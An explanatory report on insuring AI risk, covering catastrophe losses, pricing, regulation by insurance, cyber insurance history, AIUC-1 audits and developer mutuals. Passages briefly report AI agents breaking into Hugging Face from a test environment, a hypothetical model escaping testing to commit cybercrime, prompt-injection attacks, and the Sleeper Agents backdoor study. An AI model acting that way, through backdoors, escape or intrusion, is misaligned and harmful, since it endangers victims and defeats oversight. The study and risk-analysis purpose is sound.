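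### What CrowdStrike and the cyber scenarios suggest

The closest real example is a software failure that did not involve AI models. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many customers had to repair machines one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

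Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of that. The modelling firm CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, or about 3 to 10 per cent of a year's cyber insurance premiums. Trout and colleagues estimate total American losses in the tens of billions of dollars. If those losses reached $20 billion, insurers covered at most 7.5 per cent of them, based on CyberCube's upper estimate.

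Insurers paid so little because many policies had large retentions or low limits. Cyber policies also commonly exclude the first 8 to 12 hours of an interruption, and some victims had no such cover. Insurers can therefore survive a shared failure if their customers bear most of the loss, as in the CrowdStrike outage. An AI failure might be harder to contain because it may be less obvious than a crashed computer. Trout and colleagues point out that a faulty agent may appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

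Formal catastrophe scenarios for AI are still at an early stage. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues urged modelling firms to start developing them, with estimates of the worst probable loss and the capital it would consume. Until such scenarios are available, insurers can borrow from those for cyberattacks and cloud failures. *Cloud Down* (2018), by Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, examined an outage of three to six days at one of the top three American cloud providers. Another Lloyd's study, *Bashe Attack* (2019), described a hypothetical ransomware attack that spreads around the world by email.

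| Event | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, large American companies only | $5.4 billion | $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion |
| *Cloud Down* scenario, United States | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion |
| *Bashe Attack* scenario, worldwide | $85 billion to $193 billion | $10 billion to $27 billion |

In all three cases, insurance covers roughly a tenth to a fifth of the total. The two scenarios are old, and businesses now depend more on cloud services, so similar events would probably cost more today. Insurers have covered cyber risk since the 1990s, but when the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared several cyber models in 2023, their estimates of a once-in-200-years insured loss still ranged from about $16 billion to $33 billion.

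Lloyd's published a far more severe scenario in 2023, in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Most of that loss would be economic output, which no insurer has promised to replace. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown. Insurers might worsen the slowdown by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after the 2001 attacks.

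### Why a trillion dollars of surplus is not available

American property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars and businesses, had a combined surplus of roughly $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024. Surplus is what an insurer owns minus what it owes, including the claims it expects to pay. The total has probably grown since, because 2025 was profitable. The highest estimate of insured losses in the *Bashe Attack* scenario, $27 billion, would be only about 2.5 per cent of the 2024 surplus.

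However, this money already backs every other policy these insurers have sold. It must cover losses from a hurricane, a run of large court awards or a fall in the value of investments. An insurer also cannot use up its surplus and stay in business. Regulators would intervene well before that, and a lower credit rating could drive away its business customers.

The surplus is also split among many companies, which have no duty to pay each other's claims. State Farm, which mainly insures cars and homes, has more than $100 billion. Berkshire Hathaway's insurers have about $300 billion, but CSIS lists Berkshire among the companies that have filed for AI exclusions. New York generally bars an insurer from exposing more than 10 per cent of its surplus to any one risk, and most insurers set themselves much lower limits.

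If the whole industry committed 1 per cent of its surplus to AI catastrophes, it would have $11 billion. That would cover the single $10 billion policy above, or about a third of the retailers' bad year. Reinsurers could add to it, but they would take on the same risk from many insurers at once, so the losses could accumulate again on their books. Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from other investors, who would also want a return on it.

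### Pricing a risk without a claims history

Car insurers can learn a lot from last year's accidents because cars and drivers change little from year to year. AI agents change too quickly for this. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy and about 500-fold in three years. Risk does not necessarily grow as fast, but a lawsuit can easily take three years to settle, so insurers may learn what a claim costs only after the product involved is no longer sold.

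Past claims would be a poor guide to catastrophes even if the models stopped changing. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three years without a catastrophe are still consistent with a yearly risk as high as 63 per cent. An insurer would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk above 1 per cent.

Trout and colleagues suggest using technical tests instead:

expected loss = severity × probability × usage

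The insurer estimates severity partly by red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible. It estimates probability by running the system through realistic tasks and counting failures. Both tests examine the customer's current system, whereas claims data average over many older systems. The insurer could measure usage from the supplier's records of how much work the customer's agents do.

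Pricing insurance on a model's measured error rate could work well for frequent, small errors. Suppose an agent handles a million refunds a year, and in a test of 10,000 refunds it makes five wrongful payments averaging $200 each. The insurer can expect about 500 such errors a year, costing about $100,000 in total. Munich Re already bases the price of its AI performance policy partly on a model's error rate, according to Jia and colleagues.

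The same test provides very little evidence about rare disasters. If the agent causes no disaster in 10,000 trials, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 at the same level of confidence. At a million refunds a year, that would allow for 300 disasters. Testers can learn more by creating dangerous situations, but they can only create the ones they think of. Trout and colleagues say that red teaming limits the worst case an insurer has to consider. That claim is too strong for a system that can meet new kinds of attack, since failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that none exists. Several of these researchers also work for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in such tests.

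Nuclear power offers some support for their approach. Trout and colleagues say that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, partly because engineers inspected the plants. But a reactor does one job in one place for decades, so it is probably easier to inspect than a general-purpose AI model, which can do thousands of different jobs and which its supplier may replace before an inspection is finished.

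Tests could be more useful for measuring correlation. An insurer could try the same attack on the systems of 200 customers that use one model. If the attack succeeded against 60 of them, the insurer would have some evidence that a single attack could affect about 30 per cent of that group. It could then sell fewer policies to users of that model, or charge them more for the capital that backs their policies. Customers would have to allow regular testing, and the results would still go out of date when the model changed.

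### The case that the fears are exaggerated

Law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that many existing policies already cover such liability without mentioning AI, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from a few narrow products into a large market. They also want courts and insurers to consider each kind of loss separately. For example, insurers that struggle to price defamation by chatbots may still be able to cover injuries and property damage.

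This reasoning is persuasive for accidents that happen one at a time. If a warehouse robot breaks a worker's leg, the insurer can estimate the medical costs and lost wages from thousands of earlier injuries that didn't involve AI. It still has to estimate how often the robot will fail, but it could afford a mistake there and correct it at the next renewal. The same is true of a fire caused by bad installation advice, as long as the advice affects only a few homes.

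*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives some support for considering different losses separately. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and sets of exclusions. Some losses were explicitly covered, some might be silently covered, and insurers were actively excluding others. Kenneally (2026), in *Artificial Insurance*, is less optimistic about existing policies, finding that even the most relevant cyber and technology products leave businesses exposed to significant AI-specific harms. New products could fill many of these gaps even if the problem of catastrophic losses remains unsolved.

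Losses sorted into different types can still share a cause. A defect in one model could cause injuries, fires and financial losses in the same week, and one insurer might have sold policies for all of them. Cyber insurance is also a less encouraging precedent for catastrophes than for ordinary losses. CSIS says it took about 20 years to mature, and it would still leave most of the damage in the Lloyd's scenarios uninsured.

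Trout and colleagues think that businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of explicit cover by 2030, up from a limit of about $50 million today, if insurers share incident data, agree on standards and learn to model accumulation. But if insurers still exclude failures at the model's supplier, even a business with that much cover would be uninsured against a failure that it shares with every other business using the model.

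## Does insurance make AI companies safer?

An AI insurer saves money when its customers avoid accidents, so it has a reason to demand precautions. But insured customers bear less of the cost of an accident, which gives them less reason to be careful. Scholars disagree about which effect is larger. In other industries, insurers have reduced harm where they could assess the risk and charge accordingly. They seem to have done much less to improve computer security, and AI insurance currently looks more like cyber insurance than like insurance in those industries.

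Many success stories about insurers show that inspections reduced risk, but not what would have happened without insurance. Suppose an uninsured company has a 2 per cent chance per year of a serious accident. It buys cover, becomes less careful, and the chance rises to 3 per cent. If the insurer's inspections then cut the chance to 1.5 per cent, insurance has made outsiders safer. If they cut it only to 2.5 per cent, the inspections worked, but outsiders would have been safer if the company had never bought cover.

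### The tools, and what an insurer has to see

Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, describe a variety of tools that liability insurers use against moral hazard. Each tool depends on the insurer being able to observe something:

| Tool | How it encourages care | What the insurer has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | The customer pays the first part of every loss | Only the loss itself |
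| Risk-based premium | Safer customers pay less | Differences in care between customers, and how well they predict losses |
| Inspection | The insurer finds dangers and tells the customer to fix them | The customer's plant or software, repeatedly if it changes |
| Condition of cover | The customer must take a named precaution | Whether the precaution works, and whether the customer really took it |
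| Refusal | A dangerous customer gets no cover | Whether the customer is too dangerous to insure at any affordable price |
| Research | The insurer finds safer methods and spreads them | The causes of losses across many customers |

A retention is the easiest tool to use, but it does little against a catastrophe. In the $30 billion example, the developer's retention was only $0.1 billion. The other tools require knowledge that the customer usually has but the insurer often lacks. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist take Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia as their model, because it rewarded safer building. But a fire insurer could see whether a house was brick or wood, and it is harder to judge whether an AI agent will ignore an instruction.

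Insurers now influence AI most visibly by refusing to cover it. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal", since insurers exclude AI without saying what a customer could do to earn cover. Its claim that an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited for many American businesses seems too strong. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025, although some 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their plans because they feared errors. An exclusion avoids moral hazard because the business bears the whole loss, but the business gets no guidance from the insurer on how to prevent losses.

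### The case for regulation by insurance

The best-known argument that insurance improves safety is in *Outsourcing Regulation*, by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012). They argue that safety rules require information about how people behave and which precautions work, and that private insurers are often better than governments at collecting it. Insurers also lose money when they misjudge a risk, whereas government regulators are not paid for performance, as Ben-Shahar and Logue put it in a condensed version for the Cato Institute.

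Insurers have a financial reason to reduce risk, even though risk brings them customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, every accident it prevents adds to its profit. Lower risk also lets it offer lower prices and attract customers from rivals, and customers' willingness to accept inspections helps it identify the careful ones.

Cars are one of the main examples. American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests vehicles and publishes the results, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. In 2022 a researcher at the institute found that cars with headlights it rated "good" had 19 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with headlights rated "poor". Some insurers also offer discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) found that safer drivers were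 more likely to accept, and that those who accepted became about 30 per cent safer while the insurer monitored them.

Housing is another example. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that most buyers cannot judge how well a house would withstand wind, fire or an earthquake, and that the US federal government largely leaves building safety to states and towns. Insurers rate how well towns enforce their building codes, and a good rating can lower local premiums.

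The clearest measured effect of insurance on safety comes from underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Michigan used to pay for clean-ups from a state fund that did not charge owners more for leak-prone tanks. In the 1990s it closed the fund to new claims, and owners had to turn to private insurers, which did charge more for them. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimate that the change cut leaks by more than 20 per cent, avoiding over 3,000 in eight years. Owners closed or replaced old tanks because keeping them had become expensive.

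This is good evidence for risk-based premiums, but because it compares two kinds of cover, it does not show that private insurance made the tanks safer than no cover would have. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) came closer to that comparison. They studied American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that wider motor insurance increased traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care. Cars therefore provide evidence for both sides. In *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article, Sharkey (2012) praised the article's boldness but noted that some of its claims "still await empirical testing".

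### The case against

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but think this happens much less often than the success stories suggest. They think most of what insurers do about moral hazard only offsets some of the carelessness that insurance itself creates. A retention, for example, is a part of the loss that the customer has not insured, so it cannot make the customer more careful than having no insurance would. Trout replies that even a small retention can change behaviour a great deal, but the customer is still no more careful than they would be without insurance.

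Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in prevention. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 finding and fixing the weaknesses in a customer's systems. The next year, a rival can offer the now safer customer a lower price because it has no such cost to recover, so the first insurer will probably spend less on the next customer.

Liability insurers can also save money by making their customers harder to sue. Trout cites Talesh's research on insurance against discrimination claims, which found that insurers mainly coached employers to avoid lawsuits instead of helping them treat staff better. He also cites Baker and Griffith's finding that directors and officers (D&O) insurers often did little to prevent misconduct by managers. Trout calls legal manoeuvring to avoid lawsuits the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, because claims can fall while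 the harm continues.

Abraham also expects insurers to be able to cover most AI liability, as he and Sharkey argue in a 2026 article. The two positions are compatible because an insurer can pay claims and make a profit without preventing any accidents.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the most relevant test for AI because it also concerns software that changes quickly and is hard for outsiders to inspect. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces its history from 2002, when California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Customers began to sue, and insurers began to cover the lawsuits. According to a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, companies spent an average of $1.07 million per breach on legal expenses and $990,000 on detection and investigation.

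In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The department hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then require those measures or offer discounts for them. Insurers could revise their policies every year, while a new regulation might take many years. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve policyholders' security.

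Insurers asked applicants to fill in long questionnaires. Many required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). But a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if a few old accounts lack it, and an attacker needs only one of those accounts. Most insurers also based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security would often save nothing.

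In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers pressed insurers not to make their assessments intrusive. An insurer that insisted on a technical inspection risked losing business to one that accepted a questionnaire, so many insurers kept using questionnaires even though more accurate methods existed.

The insurers also learned less from claims than the department had hoped. After an attack, they often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation. The lawyers sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been missing, because people suing the company could use the record against it. Omitting these details could help the insurer win the lawsuit, but it also hid the information the insurer needed to work out which safeguards prevent attacks.

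In 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims rose sharply, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as a sign that insurers understood the risk poorly. Trout blames the rise in claims on the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent employees home to work on less secure systems, and notes that cyber insurance has otherwise been profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers paid out only about 32 per cent of their premiums in claims. The pandemic may have made the rise worse, but it cannot have started it, because claims were already rising in 2019.

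The disagreement about profits matters less than it seems to. Trout accepts that good pricing across the whole market is little evidence that each customer pays for its own risk. An insurer can collect enough in total by basing premiums only on customers' revenue and industry, but those premiums give customers no reason to reduce their risk.

Insurers also had a partial success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, but it is unclear how much this helped. In 2023, the broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaires with their claims and found that companies that used multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Schwarcz and Wolff's two articles explain convincingly why insurers gave weak incentives, but they don't compare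 attacks on insured and uninsured companies, so they are weaker evidence that security would have been just as good without insurers.

### Trout's framework

Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. His employer, the AI insurer AIUC, would probably benefit if governments accepted his conclusions, although he says the company did not fund the research.

In Trout's analysis, insurers can make a company safer only where something would otherwise distort its decisions, such as limited assets, overconfidence, competition or the hope of a government rescue. If courts, customers and managers already produced the right amount of care, an insurer could not improve on it. Trout adds two problems that developers share. Safety research is expensive at the start and rivals can copy the results, so each company may leave it to the others. An accident could also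 turn the public against every developer, while the company that caused it would bear only part of that harm.

Trout then divides accidents by size and by who suffers. A large accident costs more than $100 million. The AI examples below are his, and the last column summarises how much he thinks insurers could improve on the care companies already take.

| Accident | Who suffers | Example | Room for improvement |
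|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Customers | A user follows a model's faulty advice | Little |
| Small and frequent | Outsiders | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material | Limited |
| Large and rare | Customers | A coding agent's error shuts down a major platform | Limited |
| Large and rare | Outsiders | A model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes | Most |

He expects insurance to help least with routine product failures because customers already punish them. If a chatbot keeps giving bad advice, its users can switch to a competitor, and the developer quickly learns that it has a problem. People who never bought the product can't apply this pressure. Managers also find it easy to ignore a disaster that has never happened, but an insurer that has promised to pay for one has to consider it.

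The next step is to ask whether insurers will actually make the improvement. Trout considers four things:

| Factor | What favours prevention | AI insurance now |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | Large losses, clear liability, slow change | Potentially very large losses, but unsettled law and fast change |
| Policyholder | A few large companies with good records | A few frontier developers and a great many deployers |
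| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual owned by its policyholders | Large general insurers and a few specialist start-ups |
| Market | One insurer, or a few that cooperate | Several insurers competing for new customers |

Insurers give large policies more attention because they have more to lose. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of that attention. With a small policy, an insurer can wait for claims and adjust its prices later, but it cannot do this when the first claim might bankrupt it.

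Clear and strict liability also helps, according to Trout. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping its customer argue that it took reasonable care. Strict liability removes that defence, so preventing accidents becomes a better investment. The two sides could still dispute whether the AI system caused the harm.

Trout's best example of a specialist insurer is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that covers nuclear plants. It charges more for plants that its engineers rate poorly, and their ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports. According to a 1981 study, nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 study found the insurers' figure more accurate. Even so, Three Mile Island had liability cover from this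 pool when its accident happened. The insurers evidently understood the danger, but it is much harder to tell how many accidents they prevented.

The evidence from pollution insurance is weaker than Trout suggests. He says that insurance appears to reduce catastrophic pollution, including leaks from storage tanks, while cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes makes companies more careless. But Yin, Kunreuther and White valued the leaks avoided in Michigan at more than $400 million in total, or roughly $130,000 each. These leaks mostly harmed outsiders, as his theory requires, but they were not rare, and each was far below his $100 million threshold. The insurers could also judge risk from simple signs such as a tank's age. Their success shows that risk-based premiums work when the danger is visible, but not that insurers are especially good at preventing catastrophes.

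### How much influence insurers have over AI companies

Insurers currently have very little financial influence over the largest developers. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover would cost about 6 to 10 per cent of the limit per year. At 10 per cent, a $300 million policy would cost $30 million a year. Halving that price in return for better safety would save the developer $15 million, about two hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer would be very unlikely to delay a new model by even a week for that discount.

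The insurer could instead refuse to cover the developer at all. That threat would matter more if investors, customers or the law required cover. Otherwise a developer with more than $200 billion could go without it. Trout concludes that the market will not produce much improvement by itself, so he proposes an insurance mandate.

Insurers have more influence over deployers, since a small business may need insurance to win a contract and cannot bear a large loss itself. But they have less money to spend on examining each one. Policies that cover technology companies' professional mistakes typically cost 0.3 to 3 per cent of the limit, according to Trout. At those prices, a $1 million AI policy would bring in $3,000 to $30,000 a year, most of which the insurer needs for claims. A few days of testing by a specialist could easily use up the rest, so insurers will need cheap, automated tests if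 they want to assess deployers better than a questionnaire can.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would know what to demand even if they could afford to check. Experts broadly favour audits, testing and red teaming, but there is little agreement on which safeguards make an AI system safe. Trout replies that an insurer can still require basic protections, for example against malicious instructions hidden in text an agent reads. He adds that crude premiums can also reduce harm. If the premium rises with the scale of a developer's operations, the developer has a reason to release risky products less widely, even if it has no reason to make each product safer. At today's premiums this effect would also be tiny for a frontier developer.

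### AIUC-1 and the audit of an AI agent

AIUC-1, the standard behind AIUC's policies, is meant to avoid the weaknesses of the cyber questionnaire. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. It requires paperwork, such as a plan for responding to an incident, as well as tests of the agent itself.

In the early versions of AIUC-1, outside testers had to examine the agent at least every three months. They tried to trick it into breaking its rules, and checked whether it produced harmful content, invented facts or misused the tools it controlled. An accredited audit firm then reviewed the results and the company's other safeguards. Schellman, an American security auditor, was the first firm to be accredited. A certificate lasted a year if the company kept up the tests.

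This is much stricter than asking a company whether it tests its agents. A failed test can also lead to a repair before any customer suffers a loss. But if the agent's instructions or underlying model change the day after a test, the agent may go almost three months without another check.

There is no public evidence yet that AIUC-1 lowers losses. Certified agents would probably cause fewer accidents than others even if the certificate had no effect, because careful companies are more likely to apply for one. AIUC also has few years of claims to study. Trout and colleagues point to electrical safety, where insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with new fire hazards. Its tests became widely accepted, but an AI agent, unlike an electric lamp, often changes after it passes a test.

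The structure of the business could also weaken the audits. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, warns that developers who choose their own certifiers create a conflict of interest. An auditor that refuses to certify too many developers may lose business to a more lenient one. Weil prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer may have to pay for the mistake. This works only if the organisation that sets and checks the standard also bears the loss. A start-up that earns commission for arranging policies, while other insurers pay the claims, would have less incentive to be strict unless its income fell when claims rose.

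The industry is aware of the danger. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, an AIUC employee asks whether outside verification will become a box-ticking exercise and whether insurers will merely shield their customers from liability.

### Can an insurer judge how a developer trains a model?

An insurer can learn a lot about a deployer's agent by testing it. For example, if a retailer's agent can issue refunds, a tester can send it fraudulent requests, check whether it needs a manager's approval for large sums, and see whether the retailer can stop the agent quickly. The tester needs a copy of the agent with its usual tools and some invented customer accounts, but does not need to know how the developer trained the model.

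These tests would miss many of the accidents that could make a frontier developer liable for billions of dollars. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a test environment, so examining the products OpenAI sold would not have shown whether that environment was secure. An insurer would also have to see how the developer uses its models internally before release.

A model can also behave well in every test and still contain a serious defect. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A tester who never tried the later date would have seen only secure code. Because the researchers planted the defect, the experiment doesn't show how often such defects arise by accident.

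Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send a model questions and read its answers. For an insurer, useful access would include:

- a version of the model without its usual safeguards, to find out what a criminal could do after getting around them;
- the model's internal workings, and permission to retrain a copy, to look for abilities or defects that ordinary questions don't reveal;
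- records of the training data and methods, the developer's own tests and any earlier incidents;
- the staff who decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the systems that keep it contained before then.

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before letting insurers inspect their models. A copy of a frontier model is extremely valuable to thieves, and an insurer may also work for the developer's rivals. The insurer's inspectors could reduce both risks by working on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality. Developers may also fear that victims' lawyers will later obtain the inspectors' notes, as companies feared after cyberattacks.

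Lack of expertise is an equally serious obstacle. Schwarcz and Wolff expect most insurers to lack the technical staff for such assessments, and the best candidates already work for AI developers. An insurer could hire an outside testing organisation, but would still need someone who could judge whether its tests were rigorous or merely reassuring. For now, underwriters can reasonably judge how a customer uses a model, but they can judge a frontier model's training only if its developer gives them far more access than a normal insurance application requires.

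### What data would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of harm per unit of AI use at insured and uninsured companies. Claims alone would not be enough, because an insurer can reduce them by fighting lawsuits or adding exclusions. Researchers would also need to know which safeguards each company had before and after it bought cover. If premiums still depended almost entirely on revenue and industry, Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism would apply to AI as well.

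A fair comparison must also account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to buy insurance. An insurer could randomly offer some customers a large discount for installing a safeguard, then compare all the customers who received the offer with those who did not. To measure the effect of insurance itself, researchers could compare states that began requiring cover at different times, much as Yin, Kunreuther and White used Michigan's change of policy.

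Such a study is feasible for ordinary accidents. Suppose 2 per cent of agents cause a serious incident each year and a certificate halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 agents with a certificate and 2,300 without. If the yearly rate were 0.1 per cent, they would need about 47,000 in each group. Catastrophes at frontier developers cannot be studied this way because there are only a handful of these companies.

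Researchers would have to judge insurance against catastrophes by less direct signs, such as whether a developer changed its plans because an insurer objected, or whether dangerous near misses became less common. They could also compare insurers' ratings of developers with the findings of independent experts, as researchers have done for nuclear plants.

Much of this information never leaves the companies involved. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database of incidents, with compulsory disclosure of the most severe ones and anonymous reporting of others, modelled on a NASA system for aviation. They also suggest that insurers require a detailed technical report before settling a major claim. A lack of such records hampered cyber insurers. They cite the Closed Claims Project in medicine, which used pooled malpractice claims to develop safer practices and helped to reduce deaths sharply.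 Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting, but think governments should introduce it now instead of waiting for insurers. Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for cybersecurity until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

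## Can developers and investors share the largest losses?

If ordinary insurers will not cover the largest AI losses, developers could insure one another, or investors could take on some of the risk in return for a high yield. A group of developers could plausibly cover a loss of several billion dollars at one of them, and a law could make them pay much more. Investors would probably put up a few hundred million dollars at first. Each of these arrangements works much better when only one developer has a large loss than when a single cause harms several at once. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues still described a developers' mutual and AI catastrophe bonds as future possibilities.

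### How a mutual would pay

A mutual is an insurer whose policyholders own it. Its members pay yearly contributions, and the mutual invests the money and pays their claims. If a loss uses up its savings, it can call on every member for more money, up to an agreed maximum. In good years it can return part of any surplus to members.

Suppose five developers each contribute $200 million a year to the mutual and promise up to $2 billion more after a large loss. After three years without a claim, the mutual has $3 billion, ignoring expenses and investment income. One member then causes $10 billion of insured damage and goes bankrupt. The mutual pays $3 billion from its savings and collects $1.75 billion from each of the other four. Those four now owe at most another $250 million each, so the mutual could pay only $1 billion towards a second accident that year.

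Sharing losses in this way can help a developer survive an accident, though it does not reduce the average loss. A developer with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $10 billion accident has an expected loss of $100 million a year. If it joins four others with the same independent risk and they split every loss equally, its expected loss stays the same, but it now has about a 5 per cent chance per year of paying $2 billion. A company is much more likely to survive a bill of that size than one of $10 billion.

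### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear utilities founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident. It now provides essentially all property insurance for US nuclear power plants, according to the credit-rating agency AM Best. NEIL pays for damage to a member's own plant, including decontamination, but does not compensate the plant's neighbours. They depend on a separate federal scheme, under which the industry can owe about $158 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

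*Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015), a letter from the operator of the South Texas nuclear plant to the regulator, includes the plant's 2014–15 policy with the mutual, NEIL. The plant paid a premium of about $4.8 million, and NEIL would pay up to $1.5 billion per accident, above a retention that was normally $2.5 million. NEIL could also call for up to ten times the premium, or about $48 million. Raising $1.5 billion this way would take full payment from 32 members of the same size, so NEIL relies mainly on money it has already saved. AM Best reported in June 2026 that NEIL aims to be able to cover two full-limit losses and has never used the tenfold call.

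A member has 20 business days to pay a call. If one member defaults, NEIL can immediately ask the others for more, though none owes more than its own maximum. A member that cancels its policy after an accident must still pay for losses in that policy year. To make sure members can pay, NEIL requires them to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral.

NEIL also has considerable power over how its members run their plants. Under the policy in Clark's letter, it can:

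- inspect the plant at any reasonable time;
- ask the operator to shut down dangerous equipment at once, and suspend the related cover if the operator refuses;
- raise the premium or the retention when a plant breaks one of its mandatory safety standards;
- expel a member by cancelling its policy, with the board's approval and 60 days' notice.

Peer inspection comes mainly from a separate body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams include staff from other plants. A plant's NEIL policy ends automatically if the plant loses its INPO membership and does not tell NEIL within five business days. NEIL can make these demands because federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, and NEIL sells nearly all of it.

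Trout points out that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. Members know their industry well, which makes it harder for one of them to hide a danger. They also share the savings when accidents become rarer, which gives them a reason to pay for safety research and put pressure on careless members. Trout and colleagues describe NEIL as critical to the nuclear industry's self-regulation. That may be right, but NEIL's own effect is hard to measure because, after Three Mile Island, the government also tightened its rules and INPO began its inspections. American reactors would probably have become safer without NEIL.

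### Would it work for AI developers?

The threat of expulsion would be much weaker for AI developers because they can keep operating without insurance, whereas a reactor owner that loses its property insurance has a serious problem with its regulator.

Having few members would also make the mutual fragile. The United States has more than 90 reactors, while a frontier mutual might have five members. If one went bankrupt, the mutual would lose a fifth of its contributions when it needed them most. Trout and colleagues suggest that ordinary insurers and reinsurers could contribute expertise, but do not expect them to supply most of the capital.

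Developers' unequal size is probably a bigger obstacle. A $2 billion call would equal less than five days of Alphabet's operating cash flow in 2025, but it could bankrupt a small developer. NEIL's solution is collateral, which would require a start-up to lock up money it wants to spend on chips. Alphabet could easily pay for a $10 billion accident by itself, so it has little need to join.

Careful developers might refuse to join for a different reason. Suppose one developer has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of a $10 billion accident and four others each have a 2 per cent chance. On its own, the careful developer has an expected loss of $50 million a year. If all five share losses equally, its expected loss rises to $170 million. The mutual could charge it less than the others, but only if the inspectors could tell that it was safer.

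Those inspectors would need access to unreleased models and security plans, which developers especially want to hide from rivals. Friedman (whose own proposal appears below) points out that many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete fiercely for clients. This is a useful precedent, but law firms that examine a competitor's procedures learn nothing as valuable as a frontier model's design. An AI mutual could employ its own inspectors and give members only a rating. Trout would like developers to lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done for their industry's inspections. Borrowed engineers would know more about frontier models than permanent staff, but they would eventually go back to working for a rival of the company they inspected.

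The members might also agree on weak standards. Under negligence law, courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does. Trout warns that an insurer with a monopoly may therefore save money by keeping the industry's standards low. In a mutual, developers would also control the insurer that set the standards they had to follow. Strict liability would remove the insurer's incentive to keep standards low.

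Competition law would limit what the members could agree to. American courts judge many agreements between rivals by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach known as the rule of reason. An agreement to run the same safety tests would be easier to defend than one to delay new models. Expelling a member could look like a boycott, particularly if the law required cover and no other insurer sold it. American law partly exempts state-regulated insurance from federal competition law, but the exemption does not protect boycotts.

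A mutual would have the most difficulty with an event that harms several members at once. The same attack may work against several developers' models. Even an accident at one company could lower the value of all of them just before the mutual asks them for money.

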